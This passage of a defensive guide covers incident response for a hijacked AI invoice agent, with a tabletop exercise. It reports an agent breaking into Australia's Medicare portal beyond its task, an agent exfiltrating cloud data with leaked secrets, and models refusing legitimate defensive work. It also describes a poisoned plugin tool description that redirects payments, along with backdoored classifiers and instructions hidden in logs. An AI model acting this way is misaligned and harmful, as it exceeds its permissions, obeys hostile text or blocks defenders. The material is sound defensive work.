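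But an automated attacker can do a lot in an hour. In a case that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an AI agent searched public GitHub for secrets, found one and used it to sign in to a company's cloud. Five minutes after starting the search, it was copying data from Key Vault. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface, and it corrected them in about 28 seconds. An agent that fast could take most of what a 60-minute token gives access to long before the token expires.

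Shorter token lifetimes would reduce this, but with five-minute tokens, Tarnfield's agent would need 288 tokens a day instead of 24, and a login service outage would stop its work within minutes instead of within an hour. Malware that stays on the server could also keep requesting new tokens, whatever their lifetime.

Narrow permissions limit the damage from the start. Tarnfield could restrict the agent's cloud token to reading invoices from the last 90 days and creating payment drafts, so that it couldn't delete files or read the store of secrets. It could also accept the token only from its own servers' network addresses. A thief then couldn't use a copied token on another machine, though malware on the server still could. Paulsen's advice to block outbound connections to unapproved addresses would partly address that problem, because the Agent Framework malware sent stolen data to only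 one address and didn't try again if the request failed.

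## In what order should responders act, and who must be told?

On a Friday at 10:00, a Tarnfield bookkeeper notices that the payment draft for invoice 4471 names an account that isn't the supplier's. Nobody knows yet whether a plugin, the model, the provider, the relay or a forged email is to blame. Tarnfield has to act before it finds out, and this order protects its money and data without destroying the evidence:

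1. Save evidence that will soon disappear.
2. Restrict the agent.
3. Find out which component caused the fault.
4. List everything that component could have reached.
5. Remove it and cancel its credentials.
6. Recheck the work the agent did while exposed.
7. Restore functions in stages.

Three published guides help with parts of this. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published the *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025). The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The third is the general guidance that Nelson and colleagues wrote for NIST.

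### Saving evidence without letting the attack continue

The first two steps, stopping the agent and preserving evidence, conflict. Ending the agent's process erases the conversation in its memory and perhaps the tool descriptions it received, but leaving it running gives an attacker more time.

CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment. One reason, specific to AI, is that a model generally doesn't produce the same output twice, even from the same input. Tarnfield can't recreate Friday's tool call by asking the question again, so it needs the raw response.

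OWASP's chapter on supply-chain attacks lists preserving model files and logs much later, after the recovery steps, but its containment steps include removing the model's container and rotating secrets. A responder who followed the list in order could delete evidence before reaching the instruction to save it. CoSAI's own containment list poses a similar risk because it includes purging the conversation history for models with memory.

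NIST warns that delaying containment to watch an attacker can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain more access or break into other systems. It advises responders to discuss any such delay with the legal department first.

Tarnfield can avoid most of this conflict by pausing the agent instead of ending it. An operating system can pause a process without erasing its memory, and an administrator can then take a snapshot of the whole machine. A paused agent makes no calls, but the vendors' servers keep running, so Tarnfield should also block traffic to them.

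If the platform can't freeze the agent, read-only mode is the next best choice. Suppose the agent makes 24 calls in the two minutes it takes to copy the evidence. If one call in a hundred drafts a payment or emails a new address, the chance of at least one such call is 1 − 0.99^24, or about 21%. Read-only mode blocks those calls while the copy runs. It doesn't stop data theft, so if someone has used a canary credential, Tarnfield should cut the connection at once and accept the loss of some evidence.

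The copy should include:

- the exact request and response, with the date, model version and tool descriptions
- the original email, including its attachments and headers
- the accounting plugin's memory, files and open connections
- the relay's and provider's identifiers for each request, so that they can find their own records

Tarnfield should ask its vendors straight away to preserve their logs, since the vendors may delete them within days. Few people should have access to the snapshot, because it will contain live tokens and suppliers' bank details. Someone should also record each action the responders take and when, because an investigator may otherwise mistake a responder's login for the attacker's.

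CoSAI suggests that an incident commander be accountable for taking a model offline, after consulting the legal team. On a Friday night that consultation could take hours, so Tarnfield's lawyer should approve the emergency stop in advance.

### Telling the three causes apart

Responders may be able to find the source of the error from the platform's log, without any testing. If the tool call contains the right account number and the draft contains the wrong one, the payments plugin is the most likely source. If the call already contains the wrong number, the error arose before the call reached the plugin.

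Tarnfield can then replay the saved request on an isolated copy of the platform. Stand-in tools record each call without carrying it out and return saved or known-good data. The tester replaces one component at a time and checks whether the wrong account number still appears.

| Observation | Most likely cause | Another explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The fault vanishes when a stand-in replaces one plugin | That plugin | A hostile email that the plugin passed on faithfully |
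| It persists without the plugins, but vanishes on a direct connection to the provider | Relay | A harmless error in how the relay converts requests |
| It persists on a direct connection, but vanishes when another company hosts the same model | Provider | The two companies run different versions |
| It appears wherever this model runs, but not with a different model | Model | Hostile text that only this model obeys |
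| It persists with other plugins, another model and another route | None of these | Hostile text in the request, or Tarnfield's own instructions or framework packages |

Responders can tell whether the mail plugin or the email itself is hostile by opening the message directly in the mail service. If the false bank details are in the original, the plugin only delivered them. If they appear only in the plugin's result, the plugin added them.

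If only one company hosts Tarnfield's main model, changing the provider also means changing the model, so the test may not show which of the two is compromised. This hardly affects containment, because Tarnfield should stop using that provider's model in either case.

A model's answers vary, so each version of the test needs many runs. If the wrong number appears in 12 of 20 runs with the accounting plugin and in none of 20 without it, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But if the fault appeared in only one run in ten, 20 clean runs would happen by chance about 12% of the time, and Tarnfield would need 29 clean runs to bring that below 5%. After the runs without the plugin, the tester should put it back and see whether the fault returns.

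The replay should use the original email and date. If the model or the mail classifier has a backdoor, that email may contain the trigger, and removing one phrase at a time could identify it. A tester who tidied up the email or used today's date might remove the trigger and conclude that the model was clean.

A compromised component can behave well during a short test, as the Deadbugz server and some of the malicious relays would have, so a few clean runs don't clear it. A fault that appears when a component is in use and disappears when it is removed is strong evidence against that component. Replaying through a suspect relay sends it the data again and may alert the attacker, so Tarnfield should run the other tests first. If Tarnfield hasn't found the source after an hour, it should treat every remaining suspect as compromised.

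### How far back to look, and what to recheck

The exposure period begins when Tarnfield last had good reason to trust the component, which may be well before the first visible fault. Suppose the tests point to the accounting plugin, which Tarnfield updated at 10:00 on Tuesday. In the 72 hours before the bookkeeper noticed the wrong account, the agent made 51,840 calls. Tarnfield also has to treat every file and credential the plugin could read on its machine as exposed.

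NIST calls estimating an incident's size one of the hardest parts of the response. It recommends searching other possible targets as well as the known ones, because the attack may otherwise continue unnoticed. At Tarnfield, that means checking whether another agent or an employee's laptop runs the same plugin.

Tarnfield can then remove the plugin and cancel its credentials in the rotation order set out earlier. For a compromised model, OWASP lists options including returning to a known-good version, retraining on verified data and replacing the model.

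Removing the cause doesn't correct the work already done. OWASP's chapter on model providers advises customers to reassess every output from the period of compromise and check it with another provider or an internal test. This works well when the model or provider was at fault, but fails if the plugin returned false data, because a second model that reads the same false row will reach the same wrong answer. In that case, Tarnfield would have to compare the ledger with its bank statements.

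At the same rate of one risky call in a hundred, about 518 calls need a full check, which would take one person 43 hours at five minutes each. A script could compare the payment drafts with the separate list of suppliers' accounts in seconds, leaving people to read the emails and any mismatches.

Tarnfield could check a random sample of the remaining calls. If it checks 300 and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, but that could still mean about 500 wrong results. A sample is good enough for routine answers to bookkeepers but not for payments. Tarnfield should also inspect any notes the agent saved, since a hostile instruction there could survive the plugin's removal.

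### Restoring in stages

CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, each with its own conditions and approvals, and monitoring more closely than usual. Tarnfield might first let the agent answer questions about invoices, then let it draft payments with a second person checking each one, and turn outgoing mail back on last. Before each stage, Tarnfield should replay the request that exposed the problem and check that the agent scores as well on its regular test prompts as it did before the incident.

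NIST advises checking backups for signs of compromise before using them, and setting criteria for declaring the incident over. It also suggests giving containment measures a time limit, such as two weeks for a temporary workaround. If Tarnfield bypasses its relay in an emergency, it should give someone a deadline for replacing the bypass or making it permanent.

When a vendor says it has fixed the problem, OWASP recommends getting a written closure statement and testing the new version independently. The statement alone proves little because the vendor may be mistaken, as Trivy's developers were when they believed they had dealt with their first breach.

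### Where the guidance is specific, and where it is thin

| Subject | OWASP | CoSAI | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Detailed list, placed after recovery in the supply-chain chapter | Copy before containment; keep raw outputs and tool logs | Protect its integrity and origin |
| Hostile plugin | Find every copy of a malicious package | Disable tools; no sample playbook | General advice on containment |
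| Hostile model | Specific tests for backdoors | Return to a secure version | General advice on recovery |
| Hostile provider | Its own chapter | Divides duties between provider and customer; no sample playbook | Monitor and coordinate with suppliers |

OWASP is the most useful of the three for dealing with a compromised provider. It recommends running test inputs regularly, checking the customer's own connecting software for changes, and cancelling keys immediately. It lists an update, poisoning and unauthorised fine-tuning as possible causes of changed answers, but gives no procedure for telling them apart. The replay tests above would fill part of that gap.

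CoSAI's guidance is stronger on agents and evidence. Its six sample playbooks cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, three kinds of attack on an AI system's memory or documents, and theft of cloud credentials. Tarnfield would have to write its own playbooks for a hostile plugin or provider.

NIST's advice on trade-offs and recovery is general enough to apply to almost any incident, so it doesn't cover what to save from a model's conversation. Part of OWASP's guide is based on the 2012 edition of NIST's guidance, which Nelson and colleagues replaced three months before OWASP published the guide.

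### Preparing a fallback model

Tarnfield needs one fallback model to run the agent and perhaps another to investigate the attack. The one that runs the agent should come from a different provider and be reached without the usual relay. Tarnfield should open the account, agree the data-protection terms and check the usage limits before an incident. It should also run its 500 test prompts on the fallback, because a model that writes good answers may still choose the wrong tool or put a date in the wrong format.

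The fallback model's resistance to hostile text also matters, because models differ widely in how often they follow it. If Tarnfield wrongly blames its provider and switches to a weaker model, hostile text from the plugin actually responsible may succeed more often.

During the investigation, a provider's model may refuse to read malicious files. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, analysed 2,390 requests from students defending live systems in a US competition. Models refused 12.2% of all requests, 34.3% of those to analyse malware and 18.9% of those about incident response, but none of those to analyse logs.

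Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request if it contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even if the student had explained that the work was defensive. Tarnfield could therefore start with its logs, where it may be able to find out what the malware did without needing a model to read the malware's code. The competition data may not reflect the newest models, but the problem still occurred later in 2026.

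In October, attackers broke into OpenCode Console, a service that stores teams' keys to model providers. UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users* reports that the defenders' AI agents began refusing to analyse malicious code during the response. The team then got access to Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme that gives verified users models that refuse defensive work less often. OpenCode's co-founder said this helped. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face special access after Hugging Face was breached in July, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Applying for such access before an incident would be safer than hoping for quick approval during one.

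Hugging Face recommends keeping a vetted, capable open-weight model ready on the company's own servers. Using such a model, its analysis agents worked through the record of the July attack in hours instead of days, and no stolen credentials left its systems. A small company like Tarnfield could instead hire an incident response firm that already has one. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI tools used in an investigation. An instruction hidden in a log could hijack the investigator's agent, so whoever runs the model should give it no credentials or internet access.

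### The Medicare portal breach

Tarnfield should call its bank first, because the bank may still be able to stop a payment. It should then warn any supplier whose details the attacker may have, since that supplier could receive forged invoices next. Such a warning can take a long time even when the company responsible admits what happened, as a breach in Australia shows.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on an internal test was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which the agency Services Australia runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts released to parliament to reconstruct the delay:

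| Date, Australian eastern time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal and took public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's security team found the email | 84 |
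| 15 September | The team confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |

The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent did view aggregate statistics and the names of internal files.

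OpenAI said it spent the time between discovering the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts". That might justify a few days, but 29 days is hard to defend when a short first warning would have let the agency start its own investigation. The public inbox was also a poor choice because it suits researchers who have noticed a weakness, and OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already exploited one.

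Services Australia also lost time because its security team took almost 36 hours to find the email, despite a daily check of the inbox. NIST advises organisations to give outsiders a way to report incidents, monitor those reports carefully and take them seriously.

OpenCode responded much faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that OpenCode emailed affected users the morning after the breach and notified the three model providers. Some users still faced unauthorised charges of more than $1,000, but Anthropic and Google could block keys they considered compromised.

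### Legal deadlines in December 2026

The deadline depends on what data the incident exposed, what kind of business Tarnfield is and where the affected people live. These are the main rules in the EU and some US examples:

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | An organisation responsible for personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | To the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware; to affected people without undue delay if the risk is high |
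| DORA, for EU financial firms | Banks, insurers and others, after a major technology incident | First notice within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware; an update within 72 hours of that notice; a final report within a further month |
| NIS2, for EU organisations in listed critical sectors | Covered organisations, after a significant incident | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice |
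| US state laws | Organisations holding certain personal data about a state's residents | 30 days to tell residents in California and New York, 60 in Texas; many states require notice without unreasonable delay |

A sole trader's name and bank account are personal data under GDPR, so a plugin that copied Tarnfield's invoices probably caused a reportable breach if any came from such traders in the EU. The reporting deadline includes weekends, so Tarnfield should plan to send an initial report by Monday morning and add details later, which GDPR allows. All 50 US states have their own breach laws, which often define personal data more narrowly, so Tarnfield would need a lawyer to check the laws where its affected contacts live.

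The GDPR's 72-hour rule still applies, but EU governments want to relax it. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 21 October they backed a 96-hour deadline and a duty to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk. That is their negotiating position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* notes that talks with the European Parliament can begin only after its members agree on theirs.

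The EU's AI Act probably adds no reporting duty for an invoice agent. Its main incident reporting duty, in Article 73, covers providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment or critical infrastructure. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 73 is in a different chapter from those obligations, so a company that sells such a system should get legal advice before assuming the delay covers incident reports.

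Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Reporting an incident to the AI Office doesn't inform Tarnfield, which is one reason Tarnfield needs its own terms with the provider.

### What contracts should require

GDPR requires a vendor that handles personal data for a customer to report a breach to that customer "without undue delay", but sets no number of hours. Tarnfield's contracts with its provider, relay operator and plugin vendors should fill that gap. OWASP recommends terms on breach notification, audit rights and the origin of models. For this agent, useful terms would include:

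- notice within 24 hours of a suspected compromise, sent to a named contact and a telephone line that someone always answers
- logs of individual requests for at least 90 days, and longer if Tarnfield asks during an incident
- advance notice of changes to the model, tool descriptions or companies that handle the traffic
- the right to suspend the service immediately without a penalty
- help with replay tests, followed by a written account of the cause and the repair

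The first term should cover suspected compromises as well as confirmed ones, because a vendor could otherwise spend a month confirming the facts before giving notice. Small customers may have little power to change a large provider's standard contract, but Tarnfield can compare those terms before choosing a provider and keep payments away from any vendor that won't promise prompt notice.

Contracts only help with suppliers. OpenAI's agent came to the Medicare portal as an outsider, and an outsider who discovers a problem at Tarnfield will also need somewhere to report it. Tarnfield should publish an address for security reports and have someone check it every day, including weekends.

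## How is a tabletop exercise for this scenario designed and run?

Tarnfield could have a sensible response plan and still discover during an incident that only one employee has the bank's emergency number. A tabletop exercise is an inexpensive way to find such problems earlier. Employees talk through an invented incident while a facilitator asks what they would do and gives them new information in steps. Planners call each new piece of information an inject.

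NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (2006) distinguishes tabletop exercises from functional exercises, in which staff do their jobs in a simulated environment, and from tests, which measure whether a system works. Tarnfield will need tests as well. Participants in a tabletop can discover that nobody knows how long the agent's cloud token stays valid, but someone has to check the real system to find out.

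### Planning the exercise

The planner starts with objectives. NIST's guide suggests checking the plan's contents, people's roles and the ways in which they depend on one another. Objectives this broad are hard to judge afterwards, so Tarnfield should choose results that an observer can see:

- Someone with authority restricts the agent before anyone knows the cause.
- The players list every credential that the suspect component could reach, and who can cancel each one.
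- Urgent payments go out without the agent.
- A worried customer gets an accurate answer.

The *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) requires players to have the authority to speak for the part of the organisation they represent. NIST's guide recommends that senior managers and operational staff play separately at first, because their responsibilities differ. Tarnfield should put them in one room from the start, because separate sessions could hide the fact that its managing director has permission to stop the agent but wouldn't know how, and that the administrator who knows how may not have permission.

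CISA advises against letting planners play, since they know the details of the exercise. This is difficult in a small company, where the administrator who understands the agent best is the obvious choice to plan the exercise but is also needed as a player. Tarnfield could hire an outside planner, who would interview the administrator about the platform a few weeks before the exercise without describing the scenario.

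The facilitator leads the discussion and keeps it to time. A separate note-taker records the players' decisions. CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) tells note-takers not to prompt players or answer their questions. This is hard when the note-taker knows the answer and the players have gone quiet.

A short scenario usually works better than a detailed one. NIST's guide warns that players often spend more time dissecting a long scenario than working towards the objectives. The details also have to be consistent. A ready-made exercise from CISA (2024), about a compromised supplier that manages other organisations' IT, appears to have a mistake in its timeline. The players' organisation installs the supplier's software on day 7. On day 185, its investigators find unusual network traffic going back seven months, to before the installation. A careful player could conclude that the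 supplier had nothing to do with the traffic.

The same package has some very good discussion questions. For example, after the supplier's help desk stops answering, the players discuss who can authorise manual working and how long the organisation could keep it up. None of the questions covers how long a stolen token keeps working, so Tarnfield would have to add that. It should also word its questions so that players can't just agree. "Who would revoke the token, and from which account?" is better than "Would you revoke the token?" because players may not know the answer, which is worth recording.

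NIST's guide gives two to eight hours as the usual length of a tabletop exercise. It recommends starting to plan a simple exercise at least one month ahead and a complex one at least three. CISA's handbook assumes three months of planning for every exercise. It also recommends providing food, because players engage more when they aren't hungry.

Immediately after the discussion, the facilitator leads a debrief, which CISA calls a hotwash. The players discuss whether they met the objectives, what went well, what gaps they found and what to do next. The planners then write a report and an action list with an owner and a deadline for each item. CISA's timetable allows three to four weeks for a draft, a meeting in the fifth or sixth week and up to two more weeks for the final version. Eight weeks may be reasonable when several agencies have to agree on the wording, but if Tarnfield finds that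 nobody knows how to withdraw the mail plugin's access, it should assign that job before people leave the room.

### CISA's first AI exercise

On 13 June 2024, CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents, according to Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). CISA reports that more than 50 AI experts took part in the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. They came from companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency.

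The published scenario starts with a component much like Tarnfield's mail classifier. An organisation filters spam with an agent that was fine-tuned on poisoned data. The poisoned data gave the agent a backdoor, so it lets through any mail that contains a trigger phrase. One such mail leads employees to a fake AI model that they mistake for a genuine one, and it leaks the queries they type into it.

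Players learn the facts in stages between day 1 and day 64. A spam filter that lets a bad email through is an everyday nuisance, so they have to judge how seriously to take a small fault and whether to tell anyone outside. Government players join late, which is realistic because an agency usually learns of a problem inside a company only when the company reports it. Their late entry also leaves the companies to decide when to call them.

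Three of the four objectives in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* mention information sharing. The scenario's questions also focus on it, and hardly cover who could shut the filter down or which credentials to cancel. This focus suited an agency trying to coordinate many organisations. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that one useful result was that CISA and the companies worked out whom to contact at each other's organisations.

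Lucas, in *Thoughts*, praised the exercise but argued that "information sharing" is too broad a problem, and that planners should ask which facts each party lacks. Tarnfield's facilitator could therefore ask the players what the model provider knows that Tarnfield needs, and what the provider would require to find the right record, instead of asking whether they would contact the provider. To find the record, the provider would need a request identifier, which Tarnfield may not have saved.

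The timescale also needs to be shorter. Two months of scenario time suits a story about companies and agencies gradually sharing findings, but Tarnfield's agent makes 12 tool calls a minute. The exercise for Tarnfield should therefore cover a day or two, with most of the pressure in the first few hours.

CISA's second exercise brought in operators of critical infrastructure that were adding AI to their own systems. They and the AI companies tried out a draft of the playbook for AI security incidents that CISA published in January 2025. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily report AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA may do with the reports. The second exercise was closer to Tarnfield's position because its players included organisations that use AI but don't develop it. The playbook covers working with outsiders, so Tarnfield would still need an internal plan for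 stopping an agent.

### An exercise with a concealed cause

ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, ran a larger exercise during the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. It involved 200 professionals of 20 nationalities, with another 50 people facilitating and observing, according to ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025). The exercise materials, published in the *Situation Information file & guiding questions*, are a good model. Each inject has a scenario time and a real time, followed by questions for the players and private notes for the facilitator. The scenario covers six days in two hours, with a new inject usually every 10 to 15 minutes.

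The scenario begins with a flaw in an open-source assistant that automatically summarises mail, searches documents and sends messages. A trading company loses confidential data. Then an airport's video system, which is authorised to order evacuations, clears the building after falsely detecting armed people. In the last inject, participants learn that attackers had poisoned the training data behind both systems.

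Hiding the cause from players makes them act under uncertainty, as they would in a real incident. ANSSI gave its facilitators a separate briefing on what the attackers had done before the exercise began, so that their answers would be consistent. But revealing the cause only at the end left no time to practise removing the hostile component, so the Tarnfield exercise below reveals it halfway through.

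Concealing the cause from players is fair under CISA's rule that an exercise has no hidden agenda or trick questions, as long as players can get evidence by asking for it and the facilitator never changes the facts to catch them out.

ANSSI's summary of the players' discussions, *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, reports wide support for cutting a suspect system's internet access as a first action while leaving its power on to preserve evidence. A facilitator can judge an answer that specifies what to cut, what to leave running and why, but "We would isolate the system" is too vague to judge.

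Planners should include some dull interruptions too. Afnic, which manages France's .fr internet domain, took part in a national exercise that ANSSI organised in September 2025. One message to the crisis team came from an invented employee who had "to conduct a recruitment interview at 10:30" and wanted to know how. ANSSI also supplied a fake news site, a fake television channel and a working fake social network. Tarnfield doesn't need those, but its planners could easily write a message from a warehouse manager asking why the stock report is late.

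### The invoice-agent exercise

This exercise takes three hours, as does CISA's exercise on a compromised supplier, which allows 20 minutes each for the break and the debrief. Tarnfield should move ten minutes from the break to the debrief, because people accept responsibility for the repairs during the debrief.

| Time in the room | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0:00–0:20 | Introductions, rules and a description of the agent |
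| 0:20–1:20 | Injects 1 to 5, with 12 minutes for each |
| 1:20–1:30 | Break |
| 1:30–2:30 | Injects 6 to 9, with 15 minutes for each |
| 2:30–3:00 | Debrief and action list |

**The hidden truth.** Only the exercise staff see these facts:

- An attacker has taken over the release process for the accounting plugin. Tarnfield's server installed the attacker's version at 09:00 on Tuesday.
- The new version has a changed tool description, which instructs the model to use a different account number when it pays one supplier, Brightwell Ovens.
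- Hidden code in the plugin copies customers' names, addresses and balances from the accounting database. It also copies the relay key and the platform's cloud token, and it can request more cloud tokens while the server is online.
- A bookkeeper released one payment to the attacker's account at 15:00 on Wednesday.
- The other plugins, the relay, the provider and the models are all working as they should. The provider is merely slow to answer.

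**Roles.** Seven people play themselves: the managing director, the finance manager, a bookkeeper, the administrator, the developer who maintains the agent, the sales manager and Tarnfield's lawyer. The exercise staff are the facilitator, the note-taker and a third person who speaks for the supplier, the bank, the provider and the customer.

Players who propose an action must name the person who would do it and the account or phone number that person would use. They may look things up in real contact lists, contracts and plans, but may not touch the live agent. If nobody can find a fact within two minutes, the facilitator moves on and the note-taker records the gap. The facilitator doesn't correct bad decisions, but shows their consequences in later injects.

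For the exercise, Tarnfield has a separate list of suppliers' account numbers, but nothing checks payment drafts against it automatically.

1. **Thursday, 10:00: a supplier complains.** Brightwell Ovens phones to say that yesterday's payment notice shows an account number that isn't its own. The players have to decide whether to restrict the agent before they know the cause, and who can order it. In a good answer, the finance manager calls the bank at once while a named person pauses the agent or puts it in read-only mode. The common failure is to treat the complaint as a typing mistake, correct one payment and leave the agent running.

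2. **10:20: the log is ambiguous.** The agent read an email in which Brightwell mentioned a change of bank, looked up the invoice through the accounting plugin, and called the payments plugin with the wrong account number. The email itself contains no account number. The players must decide what to save and which components to suspect. They should save the full request, including the tool descriptions, and keep the accounting plugin, the model, the relay and the provider under suspicion. People who have sat through years of phishing training may blame the email and stop there, although it couldn't have supplied the number. If the agent is still running, the facilitator announces that it has made 240 more calls and drafted another payment to the same account.

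3. **10:40: the shutdown stops payments.** Tarnfield owes 46 payments by 16:00, and one supplier won't deliver tomorrow without its money. If the players still haven't stopped the agent, the bank now refuses its drafts. Someone has to authorise manual payments and decide which go first. At ten minutes per payment, two people need 3 hours and 50 minutes, so they must start by 12:10. A good answer includes that deadline, a second person to help the bookkeeper, and a check of every account number against the separate list. The tempting mistake is to switch the agent back on for today's payments only.

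4. **11:15: the provider does not answer.** The administrator has asked the model provider whether its copy of the tool call matches the one Tarnfield received. An automatic reply promises an answer within two working days. The players have to decide how to continue without it. They should send the request identifiers, ask the provider in writing to preserve its logs, and try any emergency contact in the contract. Meanwhile the developer can replay the request on an isolated copy of the platform. Some groups will wait for the provider, and others will treat its silence as proof of guilt.

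5. **13:30: a test points to the accounting plugin.** The wrong account number appears in 11 of 20 replays with the plugin and in none of 20 without it. The server's records show that the plugin changed at 09:00 on Tuesday. The decision is how much to treat as exposed. The right scope is everything the plugin could reach on the server from that time, including the database account, the relay key and the cloud token. The agent made 35,280 calls in the 49 hours before Brightwell phoned. A group that uninstalls the plugin, changes the database password and declares the incident over has missed most of this.

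6. **14:50: a token still works after rotation.** The administrator replaced the database password and the relay key at 14:20. The storage log now shows someone at an unfamiliar address downloading invoices with a 60-minute cloud token issued at 14:10. The players must stop the download and prevent the thief from getting another token. A good answer disconnects the server, disables its cloud identity and limits the storage service to known addresses. Waiting 20 minutes for the token to expire is the common failure, because the hidden code can request a new one. If the players disconnected the server earlier, the facilitator reports that downloads continued for 59 minutes afterwards, and the players have to add those invoices to the list of exposed data.

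7. **15:15: the decision-maker leaves.** The facilitator announces that whoever has made the most decisions is on a flight until evening. The bank then calls. It has traced Wednesday's payment and needs an authorised person to confirm the recall within 15 minutes. The players must decide who takes over. They need a deputy whom the bank already recognises and a written record of the decisions so far. Many groups will simply choose the most senior person left, whom the bank may never have heard of.

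8. **16:00: a customer asks what was exposed.** A restaurant chain has heard about the incident from Brightwell and wants a written answer by 18:00. Tarnfield has to decide what it can say before the investigation is complete, and who signs the reply. A good reply explains that the plugin could read the customer's name, address and balance from 09:00 on Tuesday, admits that Tarnfield doesn't yet know whether anyone copied them, and gives a time for the next update. The lawyer should also decide when the 72-hour reporting period under GDPR began. If it began at 13:30 on Thursday, it ends at 13:30 on Sunday. The answer to avoid is "we have no evidence that anyone took your data", which is misleading if Tarnfield keeps no log that could contain such evidence.

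9. **Friday, 09:00: a repaired plugin arrives.** The plugin's author releases a new version and says the attacker no longer has access. The managing director wants the agent back by noon. The decision is what must happen before each function returns. Good conditions include a rebuilt server, new credentials issued from a clean machine and a successful replay of Brightwell's invoice. The agent could then answer questions for a day before it drafts any payments. The common failure is to install the new version on the author's word, although the attacker may still be able to publish, as happened with Microsoft Agent Framework.

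A group that gets stuck on an inject should still move on when the time for it runs out. The facilitator can supply whatever the next inject needs, for example by saying that the developer ran the replay over lunch. The note-taker records that the players had not asked for the replay.

### A version in which the provider is at fault

In the second version, an intruder on the model provider's servers reads Tarnfield's requests and changes the account number in some tool calls. The plugins and Tarnfield's server are uncompromised. The players have no documented case of this to refer to.

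The first four injects stay the same, which means that even people who have played the first version can't tell which one they are in. The bank's call in inject 7 also stays. The others change as follows:

| Inject | What the players learn | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The wrong number appears in 9 of 20 replays with stand-ins for every plugin and a direct connection to the provider. It appears in none of 20 when another company hosts the same model. | Stop all requests to the provider. Run the regular test prompts on the fallback model before using it. |
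| 6 | Tarnfield has replaced its relay key, but a stranger has logged in to a supplier's ordering site. The password was in an email that the agent had read. | Recognise that a new key doesn't stop the provider's servers from reading requests. Search everything the agent sent to the model for passwords and keys, and replace them. |
| 8 | The provider can't say when the intrusion began. | Tell the customer which of its data the agent sent to the provider, and that the start date is unknown. Don't guess a date. |
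| 9 | The provider announces that its service is safe. | Ask for a written account of the cause, replay the failed request and keep payments away from the provider until both are satisfactory. |

In this version, the common mistake is to keep searching the plugins after inject 5 because they are the parts Tarnfield can inspect. At inject 6, players may rotate the relay key a second time, which would again have no effect on the intruder. At inject 8, they may promise the customer a start date that only the provider could supply, and at inject 9, they may accept the provider's announcement because moving back is convenient.

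A group that restricted the agent at inject 1 does well in both versions, because that decision did not require knowing who was at fault. The versions differ most in what Tarnfield can repair itself. It can rebuild its own server after the plugin attack, but if the provider is compromised, it can only stop using the provider or wait for it to recover.

### What to record

CISA's handbook for facilitators and evaluators asks note-takers to record who made each decision, what it was, what prompted it, how the players reached it and what came of it. For an agent, the note-taker should also record how many minutes the decision took, where the person's authority came from and which facts nobody could supply. These are invented entries for the first version:

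| Decision | Minutes taken | Who decided, and on what authority | Fact that nobody could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the agent in read-only mode | 9 | The administrator, who assumed it was allowed | Whether the mail vendor would still send queued messages |
| Pay suppliers by hand | 6 | The finance manager, under the written plan | Whether the bank would accept 46 manual payments in one afternoon |
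| Block the stolen cloud token | No decision in 15 | Nobody | Whether the storage service checks for revoked tokens |
| Reply to the customer | 11 | The sales manager, after asking the lawyer | Which customers' records the plugin had read |

The person who can stop the agent often isn't the person with the authority to order a stop, so the note-taker should record both names and where the authority comes from. If the administrator only assumed they were allowed to switch the agent to read-only mode, a colleague on another day might assume the opposite and wait for the managing director's approval.

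The clock starts when the facilitator finishes reading an inject and stops when someone gives a clear instruction. "We should probably pause it" doesn't count. Tarnfield's agent makes 108 calls in nine minutes, and a decision would probably take longer in a real incident, because the players in the exercise are already awake and in the same room. The record should also include any decision that nobody made before time ran out, as the third entry shows.

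Each missing fact should become a task with an owner and a deadline. The administrator could revoke a spare cloud token by the following Wednesday and check whether the storage service rejects it. The finance manager could ask the bank about manual payments the next morning. The administrator should also turn on the database's query log the same day, so that investigators can tell next time which records a plugin read.

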